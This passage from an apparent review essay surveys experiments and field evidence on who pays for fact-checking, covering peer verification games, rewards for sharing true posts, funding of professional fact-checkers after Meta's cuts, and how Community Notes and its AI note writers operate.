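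Readers did not necessarily leave valuable checks to one another. Diekmann's formula for four people gives the same rates if leaving a post unchecked costs each reader about 6 francs, barely more than the 5-franc price of a check. Many posts may not have been worth that price to anyone. For example, a reader learns little by checking a fourth post that agrees with three others, and flagging it is unlikely to change the vote.

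Peer checks achieved as much as they did at that rate because readers chose which posts to check, whereas the computer picked posts at random, including those that nobody doubted. A reader could check a post that contradicted her own report or might decide a close vote. She also had more evidence than the participants who judged news items. Two honest members who had each bought nine units would see different colours less than one time in ten, so if two posts claimed nine units and opposite colours, at least one was probably a lie.

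Partisan interests may have motivated some of the checks. A member whose *p* is 90 earns 80 francs more from a brown vote than from a purple one, before counting the 50 francs for being correct. If she has no idea which colour is correct, a check is worth 5 francs to her when it makes a brown vote just over 6 percentage points more likely. A check is worth the same to a neutral member when it makes a correct vote 10 points more likely.

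But a partisan also takes a risk when she checks a post from the other side, because the post may be true. Everyone then sees it flagged as accurate, which makes it more persuasive. If readers already allow for the usual share of lies, the gains from exposing false posts and the losses from confirming true ones should roughly cancel out. She benefits mainly when she has a private reason for suspicion, such as a report of her own that showed the other colour.

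Meyer and colleagues expected strong partisans to be particularly likely to check posts that went against their interests, but do not report testing this. If they were right, partisan motives would have helped to supply a public good here, because a check was always accurate, no matter who paid for it. Whether false reports of either color were checked would then depend on the group having partisans on both sides. With *p* drawn at random, about one group in four had no member with a strong interest in purple, and so nobody with a strong partisan reason to challenge a false report of brown.

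In half of the sessions, as a heavier punishment, the computer automatically checked anyone caught posting a falsehood for the next two rounds. This did not lower the share of false posts across all three arrangements. With peer checks alone, the share was higher, which Meyer and colleagues could not explain. Readers may have checked less because the computer was already checking known liars, as inspectors do in the inspection game when a larger fine deters offenders. This would fit the similar rates of checking, since automatic checks would have replaced some of the readers' own.

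Ordinary flagging may also have been enough of a deterrent. A flagged post could not mislead the group, and because members kept the same labels throughout a stage, others could stop following a known liar in the next round. *Moderating (mis)information*, the version published in *Public Choice*, adds that extra scrutiny led fewer members to post. A platform that relies on its users for information could therefore lose honest contributions as well.

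All of these checks were public, so the experiment cannot show how much free-riding reduced checking. To measure that, researchers would need to keep the price of a check the same and vary who sees the result. They could then see whether sharing results makes real people cut back on checking as sharply as it does the readers in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*.

A similar experiment might be possible outside the laboratory. During the 2019 European election campaign in France, Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev showed Facebook users statements about the European Union by the far-right party Rassemblement National (*Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*). One randomly chosen group also saw fact-checks of the statements, and another could choose whether to see them. Researchers could randomly divide a group like the second one and tell one half that other participants would pass on whatever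 they found. If fewer people in that half opened the fact-checks, free-riding would be a likely reason. The researchers would have to show both halves the same number of other participants, because Jun and her colleagues found that the mere presence of others can reduce checking.

### Checking other people's reputations

Reputations differ from posts about a single vote because people use reputations to decide whom to trust, and each person may need to know about many others. *The Fragility of Reputation under Manipulated Information* studies a repeated game in which participants see one another's past actions and choose partners for future rounds. Cooperation stayed high as long as this information was reliable. When participants could pay to manipulate it, many did, and cooperation collapsed.

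The researchers then let participants verify reputations. Participants checked infrequently and aimed their checks poorly, and cooperation still disappeared. This is the clearest laboratory case of a group failing because its members checked too little, but they may not have been free-riding. People who don't know whom to suspect may skip a check even if they alone would benefit.

An earlier experiment had a very different result about manipulation. In *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure*, Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini had 140 students in Lausanne play in networks of 20 for 30 rounds. Each player chose whether to cooperate or defect with all her neighbours at once, then earned points from each of them.

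| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 7 | 0 |
| You defect | 10 | 0 |

Players could drop neighbours and propose links to new ones. They could judge each person by a score from 0 to 5, the number of times that person had cooperated in the last five rounds. The score was always true in some sessions, but in others players could give up 4 points per step to raise their displayed score for one round.

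About 60 percent of those who could fake their scores rarely or never did. The rest faked them often and cooperated less. Even so, overall cooperation was similar to that in the sessions with true scores, falling in both from about 60 percent of players at the start to about half at the end.

The cheaters earned more than the honest players in the same sessions and about as much as people did when nobody could cheat, so the honest players bore most of the loss. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.27 to 0.37. The level of cooperation alone does not show this transfer from honest players to dishonest ones.

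The payoffs partly explain why cooperation stayed stable. A player who cooperated with a defector earned nothing, but she would also have earned nothing by defecting herself or by having no link to that neighbour. Defecting gained 3 points for each neighbour who cooperated and nothing for each one who didn't, so the temptation to defect shrank as cooperation fell. False reputations could do much more damage in a game where cooperating with a defector is worse than having no partner.

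The price of faking a score also mattered. A player with four neighbours, two of whom cooperate, earns 20 points by defecting and 14 by cooperating. Those 6 extra points are enough to buy one false step on the score at a price of 4 points, but not at 9. Very few players paid 9 points when Antonioni and colleagues tried that price in a preliminary session. Most people stayed honest at the lower price, whereas manipulation was widespread in the experiment where cooperation collapsed.

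Players in Lausanne also had less useful information to lose. Even a true score left out the order of a player's choices, so nobody could tell whether she had cooperated recently, and players could not recognise their neighbours from one round to the next. Antonioni and colleagues believe this uncertainty explains why cooperation was lower than in several similar experiments. By contrast, reputations in *The Fragility of Reputation under Manipulated Information* were at first reliable enough to keep cooperation high, and then became unreliable.

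The finding of no change is also not very precise, because it rests on three groups with true scores and four in which players could fake them. Each group played the game twice. Antonioni and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation might have declined if the game had gone on longer.

Players in Lausanne could not check scores, and under these payoffs a selfish player would have had little reason to, because she earned nothing from a link to a cheat whether she kept it or cut it. Cutting the link would have reduced the cheat's earnings by up to 10 points a round and might have discouraged him from cheating others. Checking would therefore have helped to punish him, and each player could have left that to the others, as second-order free-riders do.

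Readers had better reasons to pay for a check in the voting experiment than in a game about choosing partners. All five members depended on the same decision, and one payment of 5 francs informed every reader of the post before the vote. Three members could also form a correct majority even if the other two remained misinformed or voted for their own side. In a game about choosing partners, exposing one cheat leaves all the other reputations in doubt. In Lausanne, a false score also lasted only one round, so a check would soon be out of date.

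Voters could also see which posts looked suspicious, because the posts were all about the same colour and could contradict one another. Reputations offer fewer clues. The cheats in Lausanne mostly displayed a score of about 3 rather than a perfect one, which was enough to keep their neighbours from dropping them. Their displayed scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of honest players, so someone who wanted to check the most suspicious scores would have had almost no way to identify them.

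## Experiments that reward or penalise what people share

A platform can also reward people for sharing true posts or penalise them for sharing false ones, and let them decide whether to check first. Experiments on such schemes mostly study how people spread information, rather than whether they free-ride on others' fact-checking. In nearly all of them, the experimenters already knew what was true or gave participants free evidence, so the schemes did not have to motivate anyone to find out.

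### Paying for true posts

In *Does incentivization promote sharing "true" content online?*, Kapoor, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) had 908 people in India use a mock social network for three days. Participants saw five posts on the first day and ten on each of the next two, and chose which to share. Sharing had no consequences on the first day. After that, about half of the participants gained 10 rupees for each true post they shared and lost 4 for each false one. The others gained 100 simulated followers for each true post and lost 40 for each false one.

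The researchers borrowed the idea from the volunteer's dilemma, citing Ehsanfar and Mansouri, and treated sharing the truth as cooperation. But no participant's payoff depended on what others shared, so participants could not free-ride.

Participants shared far more true posts once the incentives began, with an effect of about 1.6 standard deviations, and money and followers worked equally well. Some of this rise may be an artefact, because participants saw 20 posts with incentives and only five without, and the researchers compared the number of true posts shared without mentioning any adjustment for this difference. They also had no group that went without incentives on all three days.

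Kapoor and colleagues compared the sharing of false posts by people who earned money and people who earned followers, and found no clear difference. They report that incentives did not influence the sharing of false information, but this comparison cannot show whether either incentive reduced it. That would require a comparison with the first day or with people who had no incentive. In a further analysis of the proportions of each type of post that people shared, the money group shared fewer "implausible" posts, which were false claims phrased as likelihoods.

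The payments also gave participants little reason to be careful. Someone who believes a post is true with probability *x* expects to gain 10*x* − 4(1 − *x*) rupees by sharing it, which is positive whenever *x* is above 2/7, or about 29 percent. Sharing a post that is equally likely to be true or false therefore gains an average of 3 rupees without a check. Checking it first would raise the average gain to 5, so the check is worth only 2 rupees. If the penalty were 10 rupees instead of 4, sharing the post unchecked would gain nothing on average and the check would be worth 5.

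The researchers decided which posts were true, at no cost to the participants. Some posts were forecasts, such as a claim that no new coronavirus variants would follow omicron. For posts like these, a real platform would have to wait for the outcome or pay people based on somebody's judgement.

Rewarding accuracy doesn't necessarily make people check. In *Closing the Motivation Gap*, Qian, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,419 Americans, most of whom first learned how to do a reverse image search, which finds other places where a picture has appeared. Participants then judged four posts, all with genuine photographs but two with misleading captions. Some earned a dollar or a badge for each search, and others earned the same for each correct verdict. Everyone then rated how likely they were to use such searches in future, from 1 to 5.

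| | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| $1 per search | 4.34 | 4.12 |
| $1 per correct verdict | 4.11 | 3.83 |
| No reward | 3.94 | 3.69 |

Offering people cash for searching clearly raised their intention to search, but offering cash or badges for correct verdicts did not. This fits Bodishtianu and colleagues' finding that a bonus for correct answers did not increase checking, although intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour.

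When participants judged posts again a week later, this time without rewards, those who had earned rewards for correct verdicts did better than those who had earned nothing. Qian and colleagues interpret this as a lasting improvement in judgement. But the rewarded participants may have remembered the answers, because four of the six posts were repeats and the rewards had already shown them which of their verdicts were right.

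To reward correct verdicts, the researchers relied on fact-checks that Snopes had already published, but they needed only a record that a search had taken place to reward searches. Paying people to search could therefore also work for claims that nobody has checked yet.

### Feedback from other users

Users can also reward and penalise one another. Globig, Holtz and colleagues (2023), in *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms*, ran six experiments with 951 people. In the first, participants reacted to 100 posts, half of them false, with "like", "dislike", "trust" and "distrust" buttons. They distinguished true posts from false ones better with the trust and distrust buttons than with the like and dislike buttons. In the second experiment, other people chose which of these posts to share, and most of them then saw how many users had pressed one of the buttons.

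Globig and colleagues measured discernment, the proportion of true posts that a person shares minus the proportion of false ones. It averaged 0.18 for people who saw trust or distrust counts and 0.085 for those who saw likes or dislikes, about the same as with no feedback. If people share a third of all posts, trust feedback lowers the proportion of false posts they share from 29 to 24 percent and raises the proportion of true ones from 38 to 42 percent. Discernment also improved in the third experiment, which showed both trust and distrust counts, and the feedback did not reduce overall sharing in either experiment.

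Nobody paid for a check in this scheme. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had already established which posts were true, but the researchers used its verdicts only to choose the posts and score the results. The sharers believed the feedback was live, but it came from the unaided reactions of participants in the first experiment. Such reactions cost little to collect but are noisy. On average, people pressed "trust" for true posts only about 10 percentage points more often than for false ones, and a falsehood that most readers find plausible would earn its sharer many "trust" reactions.

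The researchers also modelled how long people took to decide. Compared with likes, trust feedback led participants to give more weight to evidence that favoured the accurate choice, but it did not seem to make them require more evidence before choosing. They were probably making better use of what they already knew, which is valuable but does not add to the supply of checks.

In *Fighting Fake News with Peer Feedback*, Asako, Kamijo and colleagues (2026) used a game with 295 students at Waseda University in Tokyo to test whether feedback can teach people that their sources are unreliable.

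1. The computer picks a black or a white urn. Four of the five balls in each urn match its colour.
2. A sender sees one ball. With a 60 percent chance, she has a reliable source, which draws from the chosen urn. Otherwise her source draws from the other urn and misleads her four times out of five. She keeps the same source for 10 or 20 rounds but does not know which kind it is.
3. She either shares the colour she saw or stays silent.
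4. A receiver, who always sees a ball from the chosen urn, likes or dislikes her message. If she stayed silent, the receiver posts a guess of his own, so she still learns whether he agrees with her source.

Some senders were rewarded for getting likes and others for being right. In both groups, senders had an 80 percent chance of winning 200 yen if they succeeded, 16 percent if they failed and 40 percent if they stayed silent. The table shows how often they shared.

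| Source | Rewarded for | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Being right | 70% | 76% |
| Reliable | Likes | 68% | 82% |
| Unreliable | Being right | 51% | 36% |
| Unreliable | Likes | 52% | 51% |

Senders responded to feedback, but much less sharply than the theory predicts. In theory, a sender rewarded for being right should stop sharing once she has received two more negative responses than positive ones, and a sender rewarded for likes should stop after three more. Many continued well beyond that point. Senders with unreliable sources who were rewarded for likes hardly changed their behaviour, perhaps because sharing only slightly reduced their chance of winning the prize. Even a sender who knew that her source was bad would get a like 32 percent of the time, so sharing would give her a 36 percent chance of the prize, compared with 40 percent for silence. If she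 were rewarded for being right, sharing would give her a 29 percent chance.

The difference between the two kinds of reward was not statistically significant overall. The figures for later rounds come only from the 20-round sessions, so the two columns are based on partly different groups of people.

Senders with reliable sources stayed silent between about a fifth and a third of the time, although sharing would have improved their chances. Such caution is a drawback of penalties more generally. Meyer and colleagues found that extra scrutiny of people caught posting falsehoods led fewer members to post.

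In the Waseda game, the feedback was useful because each receiver got a fairly reliable clue for free and earned more by reporting it honestly. More than 90 percent did so. Readers on a real platform would have to find their own evidence. Asako and colleagues had no group without feedback, so they could not measure how much the feedback reduced false sharing.

### When the sharer pays for the search

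*Who Will Help to Strive Against the “Infodemic”?* (Li and Xiao, 2022) reports an experiment in which people had to pay to uncover information and to share it. The 210 students played in groups of three. In each group, one student, the searcher, saw a grid of eight rows of six numbers and earned the total of the row she chose. At first she could see only one number in each row. She could pay 2 units of the game's currency to uncover another number, and 5 units to show everything she had found to the other two, who then chose rows for themselves. In some sessions, these two could each pay 3 units to send her a message of thanks.

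| | Without thanks | With thanks |
|---|---|---|
| Searchers who shared what they found | 52.5% | 60% |
| Numbers uncovered | 11.3 | 11.2 |

People shared more when thanks were possible, but they didn't search more. In both versions, searchers spent about 22 units on information, even though what they found could help three people instead of one. Likes and thanks may therefore encourage people to publish what they already know without leading them to find out more.

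Even the increase in sharing is uncertain. It comes from 70 searchers who each made ten decisions, but the statistical test treats these as 700 independent decisions, and the difference is only marginally significant (*p* = 0.046).

Searchers who uncovered more numbers were more likely to share them. So were those who felt more strongly that people should return favours, especially when the others could thank them. Li and Xiao conclude that norms of reciprocity encourage people to share accurate information. However, "accuracy" in this experiment means how much a searcher had uncovered, since searchers could share only genuine numbers. As Li and Xiao acknowledge, people may also share more after a long search because they put effort into it. The students answered the questions about reciprocity after the game, so the thanks they had received may have influenced their answers.

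### Reputation and friction

People who share news already have a reputation to lose, so a platform may only need to remind them of it. Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023), in *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, tested this with 3,501 American Twitter users during the 2022 midterm elections. Three of the researchers had also run the French experiment with fact-checks on Facebook. Participants saw two true and two false political tweets and could share one. Before deciding, some went through one of four extra steps.

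| Extra step | Shared a false tweet | Shared a true tweet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 30% |
| One more click to confirm | 24.4% | No effect |
| A warning that much false news is circulating | 16.5% | 38.1% |
| An offer of fact-checks of the false tweets | 14.4% | 22.2% |
| A request to rate the tweets' accuracy and political leaning | 13.9% | No effect |

The warning had the best overall result because it reduced sharing of false tweets and increased sharing of true ones. Each person could share only one tweet, so some of the increase may come from people who switched from a false tweet to a true one. On a platform where people can share as much as they like, the warning might not increase sharing of true tweets.

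Guriev and colleagues fitted a model in which people share news to look well informed, to persuade others and to signal their political loyalties. They estimate that the extra steps worked by making people think more about their reputation and making sharing more of a nuisance. Changes in what people believed about the tweets had almost no effect, even when the extra step was an offer of fact-checks. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about why people share.

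PolitiFact had already checked the false tweets, so the experiment needed no new checks. The warning did not refer to a verdict on any particular tweet, so it is easy to use on claims that nobody has checked. But sharing a falsehood puts a reputation for accuracy at risk only if some readers can recognise it as false. In the model, some of the audience already know the truth, though on a real platform someone would have to find it out.

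Makovi and Muñoz-Herrera (2021), in *Web of lies*, studied reputation in a game where lying pays. They recruited 2,177 people online and put many of them in chains of three. The first player saw a number between 1 and 30 and reported a number to the second, who reported one to the third, who reported one to the experimenters. Each player earned 5 cents multiplied by the final number, so all three gained from a higher report, even though the instructions said that it should match the original number.

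In some groups, the last player could press a button to see the original number before reporting, and 89 percent did. In others, the computer decided at random whether to show it, and 75 percent of last players saw it. The experimenters supplied the truth at no charge in both cases. The results depended on who chose to verify the number and how long the chain was:

- When the last player could choose to check, the share of groups that lied was 22 percentage points lower than with no verification.
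- When the computer imposed the check, there was no statistically significant reduction.
- In chains of two, both forms of verification reduced the share of groups that lied.

Makovi and Muñoz-Herrera conclude that people who seek the truth themselves are more willing to report it. The evidence is suggestive, since last players who chose to check were only marginally more likely to correct a lie than those who had the truth imposed on them. With about 80 groups in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a small effect of imposed verification. Some of the benefit of voluntary checks came from the middle players, who lied less often when the last player could choose to check.

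The shorter chain probably helped because, without a middle player, a last player who discovered a lie knew who had told it. First players in chains of two exaggerated by an average of 2.6, compared with 4.8 in chains of three, even when nobody could check. Removing the middle player also removes one opportunity to exaggerate, but that would not make the first player more honest.

Makovi and Muñoz-Herrera also tried adding one or two outsiders who lost money when the group lied. If the original number was 10 and the final report was 20, each player earned $1 instead of 50 cents, while an outsider earned nothing instead of 50 cents. Adding outsiders did not reduce lying further. The truth was valuable to them, but the people who could check it earned less when it was reported, so it often went unreported even when checking was free.

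### Whether people game the rewards

Kapoor and colleagues' participants were less likely to share false posts than true ones, so they did not simply share everything. A common objection to such schemes is that people will find ways to earn the reward without doing what it is meant to encourage, and sharing everything could have been one way to do that. With equal numbers of true and false posts, it would have earned a participant an average of 3 rupees for each post she saw, compared with 5 for sharing only the true ones.

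The experiments made the incentives hard to game, though. Participants could share only the posts they were shown, whereas users of a real platform could collect 10 rupees each time they posted an obvious truth, such as that Delhi is the capital of India. The people who pressed the trust buttons in the experiments had nothing to gain from misusing them, but political supporters on a real platform could organise to trust their own side's posts. Raising the penalty for falsehoods would not stop users from posting obvious truths, and it would discourage people from sharing uncertain but useful news. With a reward of 10 rupees, for example, a penalty of 40 would make sharing worthwhile only for someone who was more than 80 percent sure the news was true.

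People who are paid to check posts may click on the search button and ignore the result. Qian and colleagues' participants seem to have used at least some of the results, because those who earned a dollar per search were slightly better at judging the posts that day than those who earned nothing.

Weibo's payments for corrections provide evidence from a real platform, where users have more freedom to cheat. Lin and colleagues found that the number of corrections rose to more than double the forecast based on earlier trends, while average quality stayed close to its forecast level, at about 3.5 out of 5. This suggests that people did not rush to submit worthless corrections. But a language model scored the corrections on relevance, evidence, objectivity, helpfulness and fluency, so a well-written correction with plausible sources could score highly and still be wrong.

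Some users complained about copied or low-effort corrections, and others said that people used repeated corrections to attack opposing camps. Lin and colleagues struggled to recruit people who had abused the system, so their 15 interviews may understate the problem. Gaming probably occurs, but the complaints don't show how common it is.

Weibo's safeguards may also have limited gaming of the rewards: staff review every correction, and each account can earn rewards for at most three a day. But these safeguards do little to encourage difficult checks, since someone who mainly wants the money would do best to look for three easy claims a day. One contributor estimated that corrections were at least three to five times slower to write than ordinary posts, and slower still when authoritative sources disagreed.

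## Who supplies fact-checks in practice

Most public fact-checks come from professional organisations, funded by donors and social media companies, or from unpaid volunteers. The largest volunteer programme is Community Notes on the social network X, and by mid-2026 AI systems were writing at least half of the notes it published.

### Professional organisations and who pays for them

The *2026 census* for the Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre at Duke University, counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide in June 2026 (Ryan, 2026). That was up from about 180 at the end of 2016 but down from a peak of 464 in 2024. In 2025, ten new projects opened and more than 30 stopped publishing. The Washington Post also gave up its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years.

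The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) draws on a survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries. About 62 percent had ten or fewer full-time employees, and three-quarters had annual budgets below $500,000. Most of the money came from two sources. About 96 percent of the organisations put none of their checks behind a paywall.

| Average share of income | 2024 | 2025 |
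|---|---|---|
| Grants | 45.3% | 46.2% |
| Meta's fact-checking programme | 45.5% | 34.3% |
| TikTok's fact-checking programme | 11.9% | 5.1% |

These averages are rough. The 2025 figures for all sources add up to 128 percent, so some averages probably exclude organisations that received nothing from that source.

Platforms buy fact-checks to help them moderate posts. *Some Facts About Fact-Checking* (Barrett, 2025) describes how Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, labelled posts that outside fact-checkers had found false and showed them to fewer people. PolitiFact earns fees from Meta and TikTok, as well as money from philanthropists and advertisers. These fees work much like the harbour dues that paid for British lighthouses, since the platform pays for a service for its own posts and everyone else can read the checks for free. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* found that nearly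 160 fact-checking projects were in Meta's programme in early 2025, about a third of the world total.

### After Meta's decision

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, though it kept the programme going elsewhere. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 45 percent of organisations reported lower income in 2025, and 38 percent cut staff while 23 percent added staff. About 57 percent depended on a single source for at least half of their income. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok. Francisco (2026) reports in *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* that Meta had been the main source of income for the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center.

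Meta was not the only cause. The American government also closed its aid agency USAID, which had supported news organisations in many countries.

The number of projects fell by about 4 percent in the year to June 2026, but the supply of checks may have fallen further, because a project can stay on Duke's list after losing half its staff. In the survey, the share of organisations covering climate science dropped from 75 to 56 percent, and coverage of every other listed topic also declined.

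Meta may stop working with professional fact-checkers in more countries. In September 2026, it announced that it would test its own version of Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. Bell's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026) reports that the company suggested its work with professional fact-checkers could end. Geo News' *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) describes an objection from the board that Meta set up to review its content decisions.

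Meta says that its American users now add twice as many notes a day as its fact-checkers used to add labels. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had checked since April 2025. Notes appeared on 3.0 percent of those on Instagram and 20.5 percent of those on X. AFP's selection is not a neutral sample of what needs checking, so the comparison does not show that volunteers choose worse claims.

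Funders can free-ride as well. A rumour that circulates on Facebook usually reaches other platforms, so their owners benefit from a check that Meta bought. If Meta stops paying, each remaining funder would prefer another to cover the shortfall. The survey does not show whether any of them withheld money for this reason.

### When two organisations check the same claim

If fact-checkers leave work to one another, they should rarely check the same claim. Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker in 2018 and found that they overlapped on only about one statement in ten. Free-riding could explain the small overlap, but so could an efficient division of labour or a shortage of staff.

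If two organisations divide 100 claims worth checking between them and duplicate ten by accident, each checks 55 and no claim goes unchecked. If each instead picks 18 of the claims at random, they check about 33 between them, duplicate about three and leave about 67 unchecked. In both cases, about one in ten of the checked claims is checked twice.

The second case could have two causes. The organisations may not have time to check more than 18 claims each, or they may be free-riding on each other, as in the harmful equilibrium of Levkun's model. Extra staff would help if the organisations are short of time but might do little if they are free-riding.

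Scarcity seems the most likely explanation for fact-checkers in general. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 89 percent named funding among their biggest challenges. Some also coordinate. In 2025, 81 percent worked with other fact-checkers, though this can mean anything from dividing up claims to running a joint training course.

### What fact-checkers look for

Fact-checkers' choice of claims also depends on what they hope to find. In *Why Us and not Them?*, Andreottola and Louis-Sidois (2025) examined what PolitiFact published between January 2009 and January 2013, when it was the main political fact-checker in the United States.

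| | Statements checked | Share rated half-true or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | About 2,200 | 69% |
| Democrats | About 1,200 | 56% |

Critics see bias in these figures, while fact-checkers reply that Republicans made more false claims. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois argue that both explanations are less simple than they seem. In their model, two politicians each make a factual claim to voters, and a politician who has no true fact may invent one. A fact-checker then checks one of the two claims.

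A fact-checker who only wants to catch falsehoods, no matter whose they are, would always check whichever of two politicians lied more often, and that politician would then have good reason to stop. In equilibrium, the fact-checker must be indifferent between checking the two, so he finds the same share of falsehoods from each, even if one lacks true facts more often. PolitiFact's figures do not fit this prediction.

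Two kinds of bias could produce this pattern. A fact-checker who strongly favoured Democrats would want to confirm their true claims as well as expose Republicans' false ones. Alternatively, a fact-checker might be slightly keener to catch Democrats. He would be indifferent between the parties if catching a Democrat were worth about 23 percent more to him, since 0.56 × 1.23 is about 0.69. PolitiFact might have had such a preference if its readers leaned left and were more likely to come across Democrats' claims. The second explanation also requires that Republicans lacked true facts more often and that politicians suffered little from being caught.

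The argument assumes that politicians adjust how often they lie to how often they expect to be checked, and that a fact-checker cannot pick out one side's more doubtful claims. Real fact-checkers probably can, and a difference in how well they do it might explain part of the gap.

The model suggests that a fact-checker's own goals can lead him to make the wrong checks, even when he makes plenty of them. Voters do best if he watches the politician who more often lacks a true fact, just closely enough that she never lies. But these checks would find no falsehoods, so a fact-checker who works only to catch falsehoods would lose interest, like the moderators in the inspection game. Free-riding cannot arise in the model, because a single fact-checker always makes one check and never has to pay for it.

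### How Community Notes works

Volunteers on X add notes to posts they consider misleading. The programme began in 2021 as Birdwatch and inspired similar features at Meta, TikTok and YouTube.

1. Any user may apply to join. New contributors start by rating other people's notes, and they can write their own once enough of their ratings have matched the final outcomes.
2. A contributor writes a note explaining what is wrong with a post, usually with a link to a source. At first only other contributors see it.
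3. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.
4. An algorithm looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, and gives the note a score.
5. If the score passes 0.4, X shows the note to everyone below the post. Later ratings can still remove it.

The algorithm learns each rater's viewpoint from past ratings. In simplified form, it looks for the numbers that best fit the equation

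rating = constant + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant),

where a rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful. The slant term absorbs support that comes from one side only, and the helpfulness term becomes the note's score.

Suppose two notes each receive 100 ratings, 90 from one political side and 10 from the other. All raters are equally generous and the constant is 0.3.

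| | First side: helpful | Second side: helpful | All ratings: helpful | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.5 |
| Note B | 100% | 20% | 92% | 0.3 |

X shows note A but not note B, although more people liked B. The real algorithm also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the programme, say in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a note effectively needs at least ten ratings before X can show it.

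Writing notes and rating them are therefore different public goods. A post needs only one good note, as in the volunteer's dilemma, but rating works only if enough people do it, as with verdicts that need several checkers. More than half of the notes still waiting for a verdict have fewer than ten ratings.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings and found that a small fraction of hostile raters could keep helpful notes from appearing.

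### How many volunteers there are, and how long they stay

*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) analysed all 2.75 million notes written up to June 2026. In a typical month, about 40,000 people write at least one note and about 605,000 write or rate notes. The most productive 1 percent of writers have written 36 percent of all helpful notes since 2024.

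Network models of specialists would predict this concentration if most users relied on a few specialists. But a few people do most of the work in many volunteer projects, and these writers may simply be faster or enjoy it more, which would produce the same figures.

New writers are leaving sooner than they used to.

| Wrote their first note in | Still writing a year later |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 46% |
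| Second half of 2023 | 40% |
| First half of 2024 | 34% |
| Second half of 2024 | 31% |

For a while, X made up for these losses by opening the programme to more countries, but it now has none left to add. The news site Indicator reports that the number of monthly writers fell by 8.4 percent in 2025, although the number writing in Japanese grew by 8 percent.

Only about one note in ten appears in public. Most of the others never receive enough ratings from a varied enough group. Notes that succeed often arrive late. In a field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), human notes that earned helpful status took a median of 5.9 hours to earn it. Miller and colleagues cite research by Slaughter and colleagues showing that reposts drop by 46 percent after a note appears. If a post has already had 60 percent of the reposts it would get without a note, the note prevents only about 18 percent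 of them.

### What volunteers get for their work

Unlike Weibo, X does not pay contributors. It designates some as "top writers", who can see which posts other users want notes on. Their notes also get priority when X asks contributors for ratings. To qualify, a writer needs at least ten more helpful notes than unhelpful ones, and the difference must equal at least 4 percent of her notes. In June 2026, 3.5 percent of note writers met this standard. Miller and colleagues do not report whether the privileges make contributors stay.

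For most writers, the main reward is seeing a note appear. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested the effect of this reward by comparing people whose first notes scored just above the publication threshold of 0.4 with people whose first notes scored just below it. The two groups should otherwise be similar, so a difference in how many wrote again would probably be due to publication. About 69 percent of those below the threshold wrote another note. Publication raised that share by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 24, so there could be a large effect or none.

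In May 2025, X briefly stopped showing any notes, and the number of contributors fell to 57 percent of its usual level. Some people seem to contribute only when others can see the notes, though some of those who carried on may not have noticed the fault. Many who carried on may have wanted to win an argument. Earlier research that Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite found that contributors are motivated to correct people from the opposing political side. Meyer and colleagues expected the same of the partisans in their voting experiment.

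### Whether amateur corrections help readers

Many volunteer corrections are ordinary comments that nobody has screened. In *The Power of the Crowd*, Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of such comments on about 6,600 people in Britain, Italy and Germany. Each participant judged nine social media posts, some true and some false. The researchers randomly chose which posts came with comments disputing them.

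Comments that disputed false posts made people think the posts were less accurate and feel less inclined to like or share them. The effect was statistically significant in 25 of 29 comparisons. But comments that wrongly disputed true posts also lowered belief in those posts, and in Germany they did so even when the post showed the logo of the news outlet that published the story.

More comments, more likes or a link to a fact-check did not clearly make corrections more effective. Readers seem to have treated a critical comment as a warning without checking the evidence behind it. If a wrong correction is seen as often as a right one and does as much harm as the right one does good, unscreened corrections help overall only when more than half of them are right.

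The benefits may also be small. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, ran a similar experiment with 3,000 people in Brazil, India and Britain. Short corrections reduced belief in false posts about COVID-19 by 1 to 11 percent, and most of these reductions were not statistically significant. In Britain, few participants believed the posts to begin with, so corrections could not reduce belief much further.

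Community Notes avoids many wrong corrections by screening notes before X shows them. In a study that Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite, medical professionals judged 97 percent of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate. Because of this screening, X never shows most notes, probably including some good ones.

Volunteers also depend on professionals. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite research showing that notes frequently rely on the work of fact-checking organisations. A volunteer who links to a published check saves hours of work and pays nothing for it. This is a good use of a public good, but cuts to professional fact-checking could also make notes harder to write, so replacing professionals with volunteers may save less than it appears to.

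### AI note writers

In September 2025, X began to let AI systems write notes. Their operators must first submit practice notes. At least 95 percent of the latest 50 must have working links, at least 98 percent must be free of abuse, and enough must resemble notes that people have found helpful. After that, the number of notes a system can submit depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings.

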